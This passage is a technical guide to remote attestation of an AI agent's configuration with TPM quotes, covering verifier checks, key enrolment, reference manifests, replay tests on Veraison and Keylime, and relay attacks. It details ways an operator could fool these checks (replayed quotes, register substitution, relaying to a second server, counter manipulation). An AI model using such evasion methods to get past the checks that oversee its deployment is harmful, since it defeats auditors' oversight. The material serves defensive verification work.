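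An attacker on the network can also delay or drop markers, so a verifier may accept evidence from a past epoch as fresh. Anyone who obtains the Bell's signing key can issue markers that look genuine. When each session must be unique, Birkholz and colleagues recommend including the verifier's own nonce in the evidence along with the marker, but then each reviewer again needs a separate quote.

Fifty reviewers can share a quote without a Bell if the clinic collects their nonces and uses

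q = H(n₁ || n₂ || … || n₅₀)

The clinic sends all fifty nonces to each reviewer, who checks that their own is included and repeats the calculation. The interval argument holds separately for each reviewer, with the interval starting when that reviewer generated their nonce. However, the first reviewer has to wait until the clinic has collected the other nonces.

The same draft also covers large verification services, where one server may issue a nonce and another receive the answer. Its "epoclet" contains a time and a code calculated with a secret key that all the servers share, so any of them can check it without looking up a stored nonce. An epoclet is 44 to 64 bytes long, which is too long for a TPM whose longest hash is SHA-256. With such a TPM, the clinic's software would have to pass the TPM a hash of the epoclet and send the epoclet alongside the quote. A service that keeps no records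 cannot detect an epoclet that is returned twice.

### Evidence for a later auditor

The auditor can rely on the interval argument because the auditor knows when the verifier generated n. A court that examines the quote two years later sees n only as 32 random-looking bytes. The clinic could have taken the quote in March and given the nonce to a cooperative auditor in June, who then claimed to have generated it that month. The quote would look the same. The court has to trust the auditor's records or get evidence of when the interval began and ended from someone else.

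For the earlier end, the qualifying data can include something that nobody could have known beforehand, such as a marker M that the Epoch Bell has signed:

q = H(n || H(M))

M must include the Bell's signature because the clinic could not have produced it without the Bell's key. Some markers contain only a time, such as "10:00 on 7 October", which the clinic could have written a week in advance.

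To establish the later end of the interval, the auditor can send a hash of the quote, its signature and the event log to a time-stamping authority, which signs the hash together with the current time and does not need to see the documents. The auditor should do this as soon as the quote arrives, because any delay widens the interval that the court can establish. An epoch marker cannot replace this time-stamp. In the marker types based on the standard time-stamp format, the authority always receives the hash of the fixed text "EPOCH_BELL", so the marker does not refer to any particular quote.

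The court can then conclude that the TPM signed after the Bell issued M and before the authority signed the hash. It has to trust the Bell, the authority and the AK's certification, but it does not need to trust the auditor's account of when the exchange happened. The auditor must also keep n and M, because the court cannot recover them from q.

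## Verifying the quote

The clinic's answer contains a quote, its signature, the values of nine registers, and the event logs of the firmware and the launcher. All of it has passed through software the clinic controls, so the auditor's verifier has to determine which parts the TPM's signature authenticates and compare those with the approved configuration.

### Nine checks in order

| | Check | What the auditor could wrongly conclude without it |
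|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AK belongs to a genuine TPM that the auditor has enrolled | A key made in ordinary software is a TPM's key |
| 2 | The signature verifies with that AK | A statement that somebody edited on the way is the TPM's own |
| 3 | The magic and type fields are those of a quote | Outside data that the AK signed on request is a quote |
| 4 | extraData equals the nonce stored for this session | The configuration from March is today's |
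| 5 | The PCR selection is the one the auditor requested | The contents of another register are those of PCR 14 |
| 6 | The supplied PCR values hash to pcrDigest | Values that the operator typed in came from the TPM |
| 7 | The event log reproduces those values | An invented list of files is what the launcher measured |
| 8 | The policy approves every log entry | An honestly reported but unapproved prompt is acceptable |
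| 9 | The counters are consistent with the last visit | A server that restarted five times has run without interruption |

Most of these checks rely on earlier ones. A matching nonce proves nothing if the signature is invalid, because anyone can type a nonce into a file. The order also protects the verifier. The signed structure is only 145 bytes long, but an event log can have thousands of entries. A verifier that reads the log first exposes its most complicated code to unauthenticated data.

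The auditor compares the PCR selection as well as the digest because the clinic's administrator can get the expected digest from a different set of registers. Suppose PCR 14 records an edited prompt. The administrator puts the expected value, R₃, into PCR 23, which software can reset, and requests a quote of PCRs 0 to 7 and 23. The TPM hashes the register values without their numbers, so the digest is H(a₀ || … || a₇ || R₃), as the auditor expects. The swap shows only in the selection bytes, which are ff 00 80 instead of ff 40 00.

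The checking command in tpm2-tools, a widely used set of TPM programs, had a weakness of this kind before version 5.7. SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-29039* lists a mismatch between the selection in the PCR file and the one in the signed quote as a sign of an attack. *Bug 2278071 (CVE-2024-29038)* (Gatica, 2024) reports that the command also failed to check the magic field. It would therefore have accepted a false quote with an altered first byte. MITRE's *CVE-2024-29038* (2024) gives the affected versions as 4.1-rc0 up to, but not including, 5.7. Debian's *CVE-2024-29038* listed the packages in its bullseye and bookworm releases as vulnerable, so an auditor should check the installed version before relying on the command.

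RFC 9683, by Fedorkow and colleagues, lists conditions for network devices but has no separate items for the magic and type fields, the PCR selection or the counters. The list does include a time limit, which the auditor's verifier enforces by letting the nonce expire. The Trusted Computing Group's general guidance is less specific about individual fields. Its *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) describes the verifier's job as comparing evidence with reference values, and its five formal requirements all concern the machine that produces the evidence. *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a draft for public comment, divides a verifier's work into five stages, starting with authenticating the input. A programmer who follows these documents alone could easily miss the swap between PCR 14 and PCR 23.

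### Enrolling the AK

The auditor enrols the clinic's AK once, before the first review. The TPM's maker has certified the EK, but a standard EK cannot sign quotes, and its certificate does not mention the AK. A credential challenge links the two keys:

1. The clinic's software reads the EK certificate from the TPM's permanent memory, or downloads it from the TPM's maker, and sends it to the auditor with the AK's public area.
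2. The auditor checks that the certificate leads back to a TPM maker on the auditor's own list.
3. The auditor reads the AK's attributes, which must mark it as a restricted signing key that cannot leave its TPM, and calculates the AK's name by hashing the public area.
4. The auditor generates a random secret and encrypts it for the EK in a package tied to the AK's name.
5. The clinic passes the package to its TPM, which releases the secret only if the EK can decrypt the package and a key with that name is loaded in the same TPM.
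6. The clinic returns the secret, and the auditor compares it with the original.

The package must include the AK's name. *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for monitoring firmware, outlines a basic exchange in which the verifier encrypts a secret for the EK and expects to find it in the quote. The paper adds that the verifier must confirm that the AK belongs to that TPM. Otherwise the clinic could use a genuine TPM to recover the secret and put it in a false quote signed by a software key. With the name included, the TPM would not release the secret for a software key. The name also covers the AK's attributes, so the clinic cannot describe an unrestricted key as a restricted one.

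tpm2-software, the project behind tpm2-tools, publishes a tutorial with scripts for the whole exchange. Its scripts put a third party between the device and the service so that the service never learns which TPM it is dealing with. The clinic's auditor has no need for this. The scripts are also for demonstration only, and the one for the device creates an empty file named "fake_ek_certificate.txt" where the EK certificate should be. Anyone who adapted them without adding a real certificate check would enrol an emulated TPM as readily as a genuine one.

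A successful challenge shows that the AK is in a genuine TPM, but not that the TPM is in the clinic's server. Fedorkow and colleagues solve this for network equipment by having the manufacturer install the keys and put the device's serial number in the keys' certificates. They also allow owners to install their own keys after inspecting a device in a secure location. With a single server, the auditor could attend the enrolment at the clinic and write down the serial number.

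The auditor then stores:

- the AK's public area and name
- the EK certificate
- the server's serial number and location
- the date of enrolment and the names of those present
- the clock, reset counts and firmware version from a first quote

At later reviews, the verifier looks up the AK in this record and does not repeat the challenge. If the clinic replaces the TPM or creates a new AK, the auditor has to enrol the new key. The clinic must not be able to add keys to the record.

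The auditor's checks end at the EK certificate. The Trusted Computing Group requires such an endorsement for every root of trust, meaning a component whose misbehaviour a verifier cannot detect. The auditor can detect a false prompt through the launcher and a false launcher through the boot registers, but has to trust the manufacturer's assurance about the TPM.

### One approved value or a policy for the log

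The simplest rule is that PCR 14 must hold R₃. The verifier stores one value and does not need the launcher's log, so there is little code to get wrong. Fedorkow and colleagues consider a single expected value suitable for the firmware, boot loader and kernel, which run once in a known order. For measurements the operating system takes later, such as IMA's, the verifier has to reconstruct the value from the log.

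Suppose that in June the auditor approves a new prompt that also sends requests for sedatives to a doctor. Its hash is p₂. The clinic installs the prompt and restarts the server, and PCR 14 now holds

H(H(H(0 || m) || p₂) || t)

A verifier that accepts only R₃ rejects the server, even though the clinic has done what the auditor approved. To avoid this, the auditor has to calculate the new value and give it to the verifier before the restart. If the clinic runs the agent on several servers and updates them on different days, the verifier has to accept both values until the last one is updated.

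If the verifier instead replays the log against a policy, the auditor adds p₂ to the approved prompts. The verifier extends m, p₂ and t in order, computes a value that matches the signed one, and finds all three hashes on its lists. It can also report that only the prompt has changed.

Replaying the log helps more if the launcher can load the new prompt without a restart. Loading it extends PCR 14 from R₃ to H(R₃ || p₂), and after the next restart PCR 14 holds the value above. The agent's configuration is the same both times, but a verifier without the log needs two approved values for it.

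However, a log policy is easier to get wrong. If the launcher never ran, PCR 14 holds zeros and the launcher's log is empty. Replaying the empty log gives the same zeros, and the log contains no unapproved entries, so a verifier that checks only those two things would accept a server where nothing measured the agent. The policy must require entries for one model, one prompt and one tool list, in that order, and state which later entries it allows.

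Separate lists can also permit combinations that nobody approved. Suppose the new prompt came with a new tool list, t₂, which raises the refill limit to 90 days because the prompt now handles sedatives more strictly. If p, p₂, t and t₂ are all on the lists, the clinic can run the old prompt with the 90-day limit. The auditor approved only two of the four combinations, so the policy should name those two pairs. After the changeover, the auditor should remove the old pair, or the clinic could return to the old prompt without raising an alarm.

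Using both methods makes sense for the clinic. The verifier can compare PCRs 0 to 7 with stored values and examine the firmware's log only if one of them differs. The difference may be harmless. Fedorkow and colleagues give the example of booting from a removable drive, which one administrator may treat as a security violation and another as an authorised repair. The log for PCR 14 has only a few entries, so the verifier can replay it every time. It should check the boot registers first, since they show whether the launcher can be trusted.

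### Where approved values come from

tpm2-software describes three ways to get an approved value for a set of registers: request a quote from a reference machine, read the registers on that machine, or calculate the value from known measurements without using a TPM. The first two assume that the reference machine is clean. If the auditor records the clinic's own boot registers on the day of enrolment, later checks show only that they have not changed since. If somebody had already tampered with the firmware, the tampered version becomes the approved one.

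Software makers can supply better values in a signed list, which Fedorkow and colleagues call a Reference Integrity Manifest. The verifier can get this manifest from the maker, a third party or even the device under examination. The maker's signature prevents the device's operator from altering it. But the operator could supply an old manifest that lists values for a version the maker has since withdrawn, so the verifier should record the newest manifest it has received and reject older ones.

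Sources may also disagree. Fedorkow and colleagues require every verifier to have a policy for such conflicts but don't specify what it should contain. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the manufacturer may not be the most trusted source, and that verifiers typically have a policy identifying whose values they accept.

For the agent's configuration, the auditor has to write and sign the manifest. It should contain:

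- the hash of every component, with the order and labels that the launcher uses
- the approved combinations
- the servers to which it applies
- a version number and a start date

Part 2 of the framework distinguishes values that apply to every component of a class from values that apply to a single instance. The hash of the clinic's prompt is a class value because it is the same on every server that runs the agent. The enrolled AK identifies one server, so it is an instance value. Keeping the two in separate records lets the clinic add a server without having the prompt approved again.

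### A public manifest for grant evaluation

A private list of approved hashes is enough when the auditor is the only person checking. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for a case with many distrustful parties. A public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications. Applicants who saw the scoring rubric could tailor their proposals to it, so the agency keeps it secret. But an applicant who loses may want proof that the agency used the rubric it had adopted.

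When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest containing the hashes of the model, rubric, prompt template and runtime, and puts it in an append-only public log. The hashes commit the agency to the rubric without revealing its text. The model then runs in a TEE, which takes the place of the TPM. Each evaluation produces a signed bundle that contains the TEE's measurement, hashes of the application and the result, and a timestamp from an independent authority.

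Anyone who has the bundle, the manifest and the processor maker's certificates can check that the agency loaded the approved configuration and that nobody changed the result afterwards. Anyone who also has the original application can confirm that the model evaluated it. The report on the TEE's launch contains a nonce, but an applicant who appeals months later did not choose it, so they have to rely on the time-stamp.

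The public log prevents the agency from quietly replacing the manifest after a complaint, but it does not show that the approved rubric was fair. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* likewise argues that, for software in general, a hash is meaningful only when somebody ties it to something like an audit, and that a public log does not guarantee that anyone inspected the software. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own manifest, and would prefer that a regulator or another independent body keep it. The design is a proposal with no reported implementation, so its costs are unknown.

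The clinic's auditor could use the idea by publishing a hash of each signed manifest. If a patient sued two years later, the auditor could then show which prompt had approval on a given date.

### The check with tpm2-tools

The clinic can produce its quote with one command:

```
tpm2_quote --key-context ak.ctx \
  --pcr-list sha256:0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7,14 \
  --qualification nonce.bin --hash-algorithm sha256 \
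  --pcr pcrs.bin --message quote.bin --signature quote.sig
```

It sends the last three files to the auditor, who runs another:

```
tpm2_checkquote --public ak.pem \
  --qualification nonce.bin --pcr pcrs.bin \
  --message quote.bin --signature quote.sig
```

The auditor must take ak.pem from the enrolment record and nonce.bin from the session record. If the clinic supplied these files, it could send an old quote with its matching nonce, or a fake quote signed with a software key, and the command would report success. A trial run on a single computer does not expose this mistake because both commands use the same files.

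In version 5.7 or later, tpm2_checkquote checks the signature, the magic field and the nonce, and checks that the supplied PCR values match the signed digest. It does not take an event log, a list of approved values or the counters from an earlier visit, so the auditor has to check those separately. The auditor also has to compare the quote's PCR selection with the request, and can use tpm2_print to display the quote's fields.

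The tutorial's scripts check the machine's state by comparing pcrDigest with a stored, approved value. Because pcrDigest covers all the selected registers together, a mismatch does not show which register changed.

### Repeating the check with Keylime

An auditor who wants to check the clinic every hour needs a service. Keylime runs a program on each server that answers requests for quotes over the network. Each request contains a new nonce and a mask, a number whose bits select the registers. Keylime's documentation uses the mask 0x10401 as an example:

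0x10401 = 65,536 + 1,024 + 1 = 2¹⁶ + 2¹⁰ + 2⁰

The mask selects PCRs 0, 10 and 16. PCR 0 holds the first firmware measurements, and selecting it makes the program return the firmware's event log. Selecting PCR 10 adds IMA's log of measured files to the answer. PCR 16 holds the digest of the program's public key, and the answer also includes the key itself unless the request excludes it.

With this mask, PCR 0 is the only boot register the TPM signs, although the firmware's log also has entries for the others. The first entry in IMA's log, boot_aggregate, is the kernel's hash of the boot registers, so a verifier can use it to check the rest. Requesting more registers is easier. The clinic's selection of PCRs 0 to 7 and 14 has the mask 0x40ff. But Keylime's answer has no field for the launcher's log, so the clinic would have to deliver that log another way or measure the agent's files with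 IMA.

IMA's log grows as programs open files, so a Keylime request can specify the entry at which the log should start, which avoids sending the whole log every hour. If the verifier has processed 5,000 entries and kept the resulting PCR 10 value, it can request only the later entries and continue from that value. After a restart, the log and PCR 10 begin again, and the verifier has to start from the first entry. The verifier should use the signed reset count to detect a restart, because the TPM does not sign the other indicator in the response, the number of seconds since the server started.

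### Comparing the counters with the last visit

Suppose the clinic's maintenance records show two restarts since March. If resetCount has gone up by two, it matches the records. If it has gone up by five, the auditor should ask about the other three restarts. Power cuts may have caused them, but the clinic could also have run an edited prompt between them.

If neither resetCount nor restartCount has changed, PCR 14 has not been reset since the last visit. Today's log for PCR 14 must therefore begin with the same entries as the earlier log, followed by any new ones. A verifier that has kept the old log can check this directly.

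The clock and both counters can also go down. According to tpm2-software, resetCount counts the restarts since somebody last cleared the TPM, and clearing also sets the clock back to zero. A reviewer who sees a lower value than last time therefore needs an explanation. An administrator who cleared the TPM and could still load the same AK might try to hide the clearing by restarting the server until resetCount reached its earlier value and then moving the clock forward. The counters are more reliable for finding careless restarts than for catching an administrator who plans around them.

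### When a check fails

A failed check may come from a fault in the verifier, a routine change at the clinic or an attempt to deceive the auditor. The table lists the likely causes of each symptom.

| Symptom | Likely harmless cause | Deception to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Signature fails | The verifier included the two-byte length in front of the structure, or the clinic has a new AK | Somebody changed the quote or signed it with another key |
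| Wrong nonce | The clinic passed the nonce to the TPM as text instead of bytes, or the answer belongs to another session | The clinic replayed an old quote |
| Wrong selection | The requested bank is switched off, or the clinic's script has a different list of registers | The clinic left out PCR 14 or put a resettable register in its place |
| Digest mismatch | The verifier used the bank's hash function instead of the signature scheme's, or a register changed before the clinic read the values | Somebody edited the PCR values |
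| Log does not reproduce the register | The launcher added an entry between the reading of the log and the quote, or the register did not start at zero | Somebody removed or altered an entry |
| Unknown log entry | A routine update, a re-saved tool list or an approved prompt that is missing from the manifest | The clinic runs an unapproved prompt, model or tool list |
| Unexpected reset count | A power cut, or maintenance that nobody recorded | The clinic ran another configuration between restarts |

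## Testing whether a verifier rejects an old quote

A verifier that skips a check raises no error, so its owner has to test it with evidence it should reject. Sokolov did this in two 2026 studies, using quotes that cover an AI agent's output. One study tested a short checking script, and the other tested an open-source verifier that other people wrote.

### Four cases on an emulated TPM

Sokolov did the feasibility run on one workstation with the TPM emulator swtpm. A simulated start-up extended PCRs 0 to 3, using a placeholder for the model's hash in PCR 3. The quote's qualifying data combined the hash of a made-up agent output with a fresh nonce.

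The checking script ran tpm2_checkquote on the signature and the qualifying data, then compared the PCRs with values recorded in the good state.

| Case | What the script received | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good quote | Approved state, fresh nonce | Attested |
| Swapped model | A valid quote with a different digest in PCR 3 | Contested |
| Replayed quote | The good quote again, under a new nonce | Expired |
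| Forged output | The good quote with a different output | Rejected |

The last two cases test the same comparison. The qualifying data depend on both the nonce and the output, so a mismatch appears if either is wrong. In a real review, the auditor could not tell from the mismatch alone whether the clinic had replayed an old quote or altered the output.

A verifier can pass all four cases and still be incomplete. The run used tpm2-tools 5.6, and releases before 5.7 did not check the magic field and had a weakness in how they handled the PCR selection. Unless the Linux distribution had patched them, both faults were present during the run, and all four cases still gave the right verdict because none of them tests for either fault. The script also did not check whether the AK belonged to a genuine TPM.

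### The run through Project Veraison

The second study used Project Veraison, a verifier that began at Arm and now belongs to the Linux Foundation's Confidential Computing Consortium. Veraison's common framework issues nonces and signs results. Each kind of evidence has its own module, called a scheme, that reads and evaluates it. Sokolov ran a local copy of Veraison with tpm-enacttrust, one of its schemes for TPM quotes.

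The emulated TPM's registers started at zero, and PCRs 1 to 4 each received one measurement. PCRs 1 to 3 received hashes of the texts "firmware-v1", "bootloader-v1" and "kernel-v1", and PCR 4 received the hash of the agent's output. No register held a measurement of the model this time. The qualifying data contained only the nonce, because PCR 4 already tied the output to the quote.

Before the tests, Sokolov gave Veraison the AK's public half and the expected digest of the four registers. In each test, Veraison opened a session and issued a 32-byte nonce, the test program submitted a quote, and Veraison returned a signed result.

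The result contains an overall status and a value for each of several properties, such as the programs on the machine ("executables"). The values follow AR4SI, a draft IETF scale. On this scale, 32 to 95 is a warning and 96 to 127 is "contraindicated", meaning the evidence counts against trusting the machine.

| Quote | Value for executables | Overall status |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | Affirming |
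| Different output extended into PCR 4 | 33 | Contraindicated |
| One byte changed in the signed structure | 99 | Contraindicated |

The value 33 is odd because it is only a warning on the AR4SI scale, while the overall status is the more serious "contraindicated". Sokolov left this as a question for Veraison's maintainers. Software that acts on these results should read the overall status, because if it rejected only values of 96 and above, it would accept a changed register.

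For the good quote and the changed output, Veraison gave every other property the value 0, meaning no conclusion. AR4SI has a separate property for configuration, but this scheme reports every PCR mismatch under executables, so an auditor looking for an edited system prompt under "configuration" would not find it.

When Sokolov changed the last byte of the structure, Veraison set all the properties to 99 and reported that it could not verify the signature. The reported reason matters because that byte belongs to the PCR digest, so a verifier that compared digests but never checked signatures would also have rejected this quote.

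In the changed-output case, Veraison could recognise the right digest only because Sokolov had calculated it from the output and supplied it beforehand, so the case proves less than it might seem to. In normal use, nobody knows an agent's output in advance, and every new output changes PCR 4. Sokolov's *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, describes the fixed value as a constraint of the experiment and advises against it in practice. Instead, the verifier stores the register's approved value before any output, replays the extend for the record it has received and compares the result with the signed digest. The clinic's R₃ does not have this problem, because the auditor knows the approved files before the check.

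### A nonce that the scheme never read

The feasibility run had a verdict for replayed quotes, but Sokolov found no equivalent in tpm-enacttrust. The scheme checked the signature and compared the PCR digest with the approved one. A search of its source code for "nonce" and "extradata" found no matches, so the scheme did not check the field that shows whether a quote is recent.

The omission was not visible in Veraison's results because the framework copied the session's nonce into the eat_nonce field of every result. An auditor who compared this field with the nonce they had sent would find a match even if the clinic had submitted a quote from March. Tschofenig and colleagues' option of comparing the nonce in the verifier's result works only if the verifier copied that nonce from the evidence, but Veraison copied it from its own session record.

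Sokolov then read the code of four more schemes to see whether they had the same gap.

| Scheme | Evidence | Compares the nonce? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| psa-iot | Small Arm devices | Yes | Source code |
| arm-cca | Arm confidential virtual machines | Yes | Source code |
| sevsnp | AMD SEV-SNP reports | Yes | Source code |
| tpm-enacttrust | TPM quotes | No | Source code and test runs |
| parsec-tpm | TPM quotes | No | Source code |

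The framework leaves the comparison to each scheme, so the programmers of every scheme have to remember it.

Sokolov's study states that the unmodified scheme accepts a replayed quote. According to a later draft, however, Sokolov never submitted one to that version during the run, so the claim is based on reading the code. The inference is strong because the scheme does not read the nonce and, according to the draft, no other layer compared it either. Submitting a saved quote to a new session would have confirmed the claim in a few minutes.

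A verifier can also make the comparison and still accept old quotes. Vulners' *CVE-2026-6420* describes a flaw in Keylime, whose verifier used a hard-coded nonce instead of a random one. An attacker with full control of a monitored machine could collect valid quotes in advance and replay them after tampering with it. Someone checking Keylime's code for a missing comparison could have overlooked the hard-coded nonce, but a replay test would expose either fault.

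### The two-part fix

The first part of Sokolov's fix is one line of code that makes tpm-enacttrust pass on the contents of extraData along with the PCR digest. The second is a policy, a short rule that Veraison applies to the scheme's findings, which compares the quote's nonce with the session's nonce. If they differ, the policy changes the overall status to "contraindicated". Otherwise, it leaves the scheme's verdict unchanged.

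With both parts installed, Sokolov submitted a good quote to the session it was made for, and Veraison returned "affirming". Sokolov then submitted the same bytes to a new session, and Veraison returned "contraindicated". The two submissions were checked against the same policy and differed only in the nonce that Veraison expected, so the nonce comparison must have caused the rejection.

The fix needs both the line of code and the policy. With only the line of code, Veraison has the nonce but does not compare it, so an old quote still passes. If only the policy is added, Veraison has no nonce from the quote to compare, and the rule as Sokolov wrote it would treat every quote as old.

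The policy also has to deal with two ways of writing the nonce as text. Veraison presents the quote's nonce in standard base64, which uses 64 characters including + and /. It presents the session's nonce in a variant that uses - and _ instead. A direct comparison fails whenever the nonce contains one of these characters. For a random 32-byte nonce, 42 of the text characters could be affected, so the chance that none of them is equals

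(62/64)⁴² ≈ 0.26

Without a conversion, Veraison would reject about three in four valid quotes. A developer who tested only one valid quote would have roughly a one-in-four chance of missing the fault.

The policy changes only the overall status, so software that reads only the value for executables would still accept the replay.

Restarting the service does not install the fix, because Veraison's build process compiles the schemes into container images. An ordinary rebuild may also reuse a stored copy of the old scheme, so Sokolov recommends a clean rebuild.

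Sokolov reported the gap to Veraison as issue 427 on 28 June 2026, before publishing the study. On 10 July, a Veraison contributor opened pull request 432, which adds the first part of the fix, along with tests for replayed quotes. A maintainer had approved it by early August, but Sokolov does not report that it had been merged. As Sokolov describes it, the pull request does not include the policy, so anyone who uses tpm-enacttrust would still have to add their own after a merge.

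If an auditor cannot change the verifier, Sokolov's draft requires the surrounding application to reject any result whose freshness it cannot confirm. The auditor's program could check freshness by comparing the quote's extraData with the stored nonce. It should read extraData from the same copy of the quote that it submits to Veraison, since Veraison's verdict on the signature applies only to the bytes it received.

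### How far the results can be trusted

One person designed, ran and reported both studies. The closest thing to independent confirmation came from Veraison, where a contributor wrote a fix and a maintainer approved it. Sokolov has published the scripts, quotes and decoded results of the Veraison run, so others can repeat it. The files from the feasibility run are available only on request.

Both runs used emulated TPMs and made-up records, and neither involved an agent. They therefore provide no evidence that a launcher can measure a real agent correctly or that a hardware TPM protects its keys. Sokolov planned to repeat the Veraison run with a hardware TPM from STMicroelectronics at an IETF hackathon in Vienna on 18 and 19 July 2026, but Sokolov's draft of 31 August still reports no hardware run.

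These limits hardly affect the finding about the nonce, because a hardware TPM would put the nonce in the same field and tpm-enacttrust would still ignore it. Anyone can confirm this by reading the code.

A more important limit is that this is a reference scheme maintained by a community, and Sokolov does not claim that any production service relied on it. The study calls the verifier "conformant" and the scheme "deployed", but the later draft says that the run is not a claim of conformance. Two faulty schemes in one project show that experienced programmers can leave out the comparison, but not how common the omission is in verifiers that companies use.

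### An acceptance test with four quotes

The auditor can use Sokolov's cases to test any verifier before relying on it. An emulated TPM is good enough for this, but the auditor has to enrol its AK for the test and should remove that AK afterwards.

The test should run on the installed verifier, with the same policy and approved values that the auditor will use for the clinic:

1. Start the test machine with the approved configuration. Open a session, request a quote over its nonce and submit the answer. Keep a copy of everything sent.
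2. Open a new session and submit the saved answer from step 1 without changing it.
3. Delete the opioid rule from the system prompt and restart the machine. Open a new session and submit a fresh quote with the accurate event log.
4. Restore the approved prompt and restart. Open a new session, request a fresh quote and flip one bit in the signed structure before submitting it.

| Submission | Expected result | If the result is different |
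|---|---|---|
| Good quote | Accepted | The set-up is wrong, or the verifier has a fault that affects honest answers |
| Quote from an earlier session | Rejected because of the nonce | The verifier does not compare the nonce, or it issues the same nonce every time |
| Changed configuration | Rejected because of an unapproved measurement | The launcher did not measure the prompt, the quote does not cover its register, or the approved values are too broad |
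| Flipped bit | Rejected because of the signature | The verifier does not check the signature, or ignores a failed check |

The other three results are only informative if the verifier accepts the good quote, because a verifier that rejects everything would also pass those three cases. Sokolov found several set-up mistakes that cause an honest submission to Veraison to fail. The machine's identifier has to be the same in the record of its key, the record of its approved digest and the evidence. The tpm-enacttrust scheme also requires a P-256 elliptic-curve AK, so an RSA key does not work.

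In the old-quote case, only the session should change. If the auditor updates the approved values between steps 1 and 2, the verifier may reject the saved quote because of its PCR digest, and the auditor will not notice that the nonce comparison is missing. The same can happen if the new session expires before the quote arrives. The auditor should submit the old quote promptly and check the reason for the rejection. Sokolov's draft likewise calls for each test to state which layer should reject the evidence, since "invalid" alone does not help diagnose a fault.

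If the verifier accepts the old quote, the auditor can compare the nonces from the two sessions. Identical nonces point to a fault like Keylime's, and different ones suggest that the verifier never checks the quote's nonce against the current session's. A nonce in the verifier's result does not show that it made this check, because that nonce may come from the session record instead of the quote.

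The changed-configuration case covers only the file the auditor edited. A launcher may measure the prompt but miss an adapter or the decoding settings, so step 3 is worth repeating for each item in the approved configuration. This part of the test needs the clinic's real launcher on the test machine, because a script that extends made-up digests, as in Sokolov's runs, tests the verifier but not the launcher's measurements.

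In the flipped-bit case, a change to the nonce, the PCR selection or the digest could trigger another check and hide a missing signature check. In the clinic's 145-byte structure, the lowest bit of byte 83, the last byte of the clock, is a suitable choice. Flipping it changes the clock by one millisecond, which only the signature check should detect.

Two more submissions are useful for the clinic. One is a valid quote sent with an altered output, which should fail if the auditor binds outputs to quotes. The other is a quote that has the right digest but covers PCR 23 instead of PCR 14, which the verifier should reject. Sokolov did not test this substitution, but describes tpm-enacttrust as checking only the signature and the PCR digest, so that scheme might accept it.

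The auditor should repeat the test after every update to the verifier or its policy. An update can remove a local fix, and a rebuilt service may still contain the old code, as can happen with Veraison's build process.

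## What a fresh and valid quote leaves unproven

On Thursday morning, the clinic's quote passes every check. The enrolled AK signed it, it contains the auditor's nonce, and PCR 14 held R₃. That afternoon, a patient could still receive opioids that no doctor approved, even though the quote was accurate. Another server might handle the request, or the approved agent might not follow its prompt.

### Which machine answered

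Suppose the clinic serves patients from a second server that uses an edited prompt. When the auditor sends a nonce, the second server forwards it to the enrolled server and passes back the resulting quote. The quote comes from the right TPM, so enrolling the AK does not reveal that the second server relayed it.

The auditor can't detect the forwarding by timing the reply either. Forwarding a message within one building adds perhaps a thousandth of a second, which is lost in the normal variation in quote times. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that 500 quotes on a hardware TPM took around 0.55 seconds each, with some much slower.

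A better defence is to include the connection's public key k in the qualifying data. This works only if the matching private key never leaves the inspected server and the quote refers to the connection that carries the agent's answers.

Protocols that send the evidence too early can fail the second condition. *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), an individual IETF draft, concerns evidence sent during the setup of a connection over TLS, the usual protocol for encrypted connections. Such evidence may not be tied strongly enough to the data that follow, so a client can accept evidence from one machine while talking to another. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

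In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) is less worried about protocols that put the server's certificate into the evidence, because an attacker then needs the matching private key. Sakurai assumes such keys leak only through physical attacks. That is reasonable for a TEE, but the clinic's administrator might copy a key from an ordinary server's memory, so the approved system has to prevent such copying.

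Binding the evidence to a value that lasts for one connection leaves less to steal. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which uses the public value Y that a server generates for the key exchange in TLS 1.3. It computes

b = H(Encode(server role, group, Y))

where the group identifies the type of key exchange. The client calculates b from the Y it received and compares the two, so evidence made for another connection fails. With a TPM, the clinic could use H(n || b) as the qualifying data.

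Software that can request a quote over any b could still vouch for another machine's connection. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses SELinux, a Linux access-control system, to restrict the AK to a single attesting program, and measures the SELinux policy at start-up. It also detects relays, but this requires Intel SGX, so a server that has only a TPM can't do it. SGX-protected code in the attesting program and in the application derives the same key only if both run on the same machine, and the application rejects evidence made without that key.

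All of this covers only the auditor's own connection, so the clinic could route the auditor to the inspected server and patients to the other one. The pharmacy could narrow that gap by accepting only orders signed with a key that the quote names and that the approved software never releases. The second server could then still talk to patients, but it could order for them only through the approved agent.

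### Tying evidence to a physical machine

The problem is harder in a rented data centre, where the auditor can't record the machine's serial number. A confidential virtual machine's report identifies its code and shows that the processor is genuine, but it doesn't show which building the processor is in. An operator could run the virtual machine on hardware at home, get TPM evidence from a reputable cloud server, and present the report and the TPM evidence together.

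Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to stop this. In its stronger version, the operator rents a whole physical server and controls the host software, and the evidence has to fit together as follows:

1. Intel TXT, a processor feature for measured launches, records the hypervisor, the vTPM program and a small attestation agent in PCRs 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
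2. The vTPM creates an AK that works only while those registers hold the approved values.
3. The physical TPM signs a digest of that AK's public half, and the virtual machine puts a hash of the same key in its TDX report.
4. The verifier sends a nonce that goes into both the TDX report and the TPM quote. It checks both, compares their register values and confirms that the cloud provider certified the TPM's EK.

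The provider's certificate identifies the machine, and the register comparison is meant to show that the virtual machine runs on it. But two servers with identical software have identical register values, as Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison would prove little without the linked keys.

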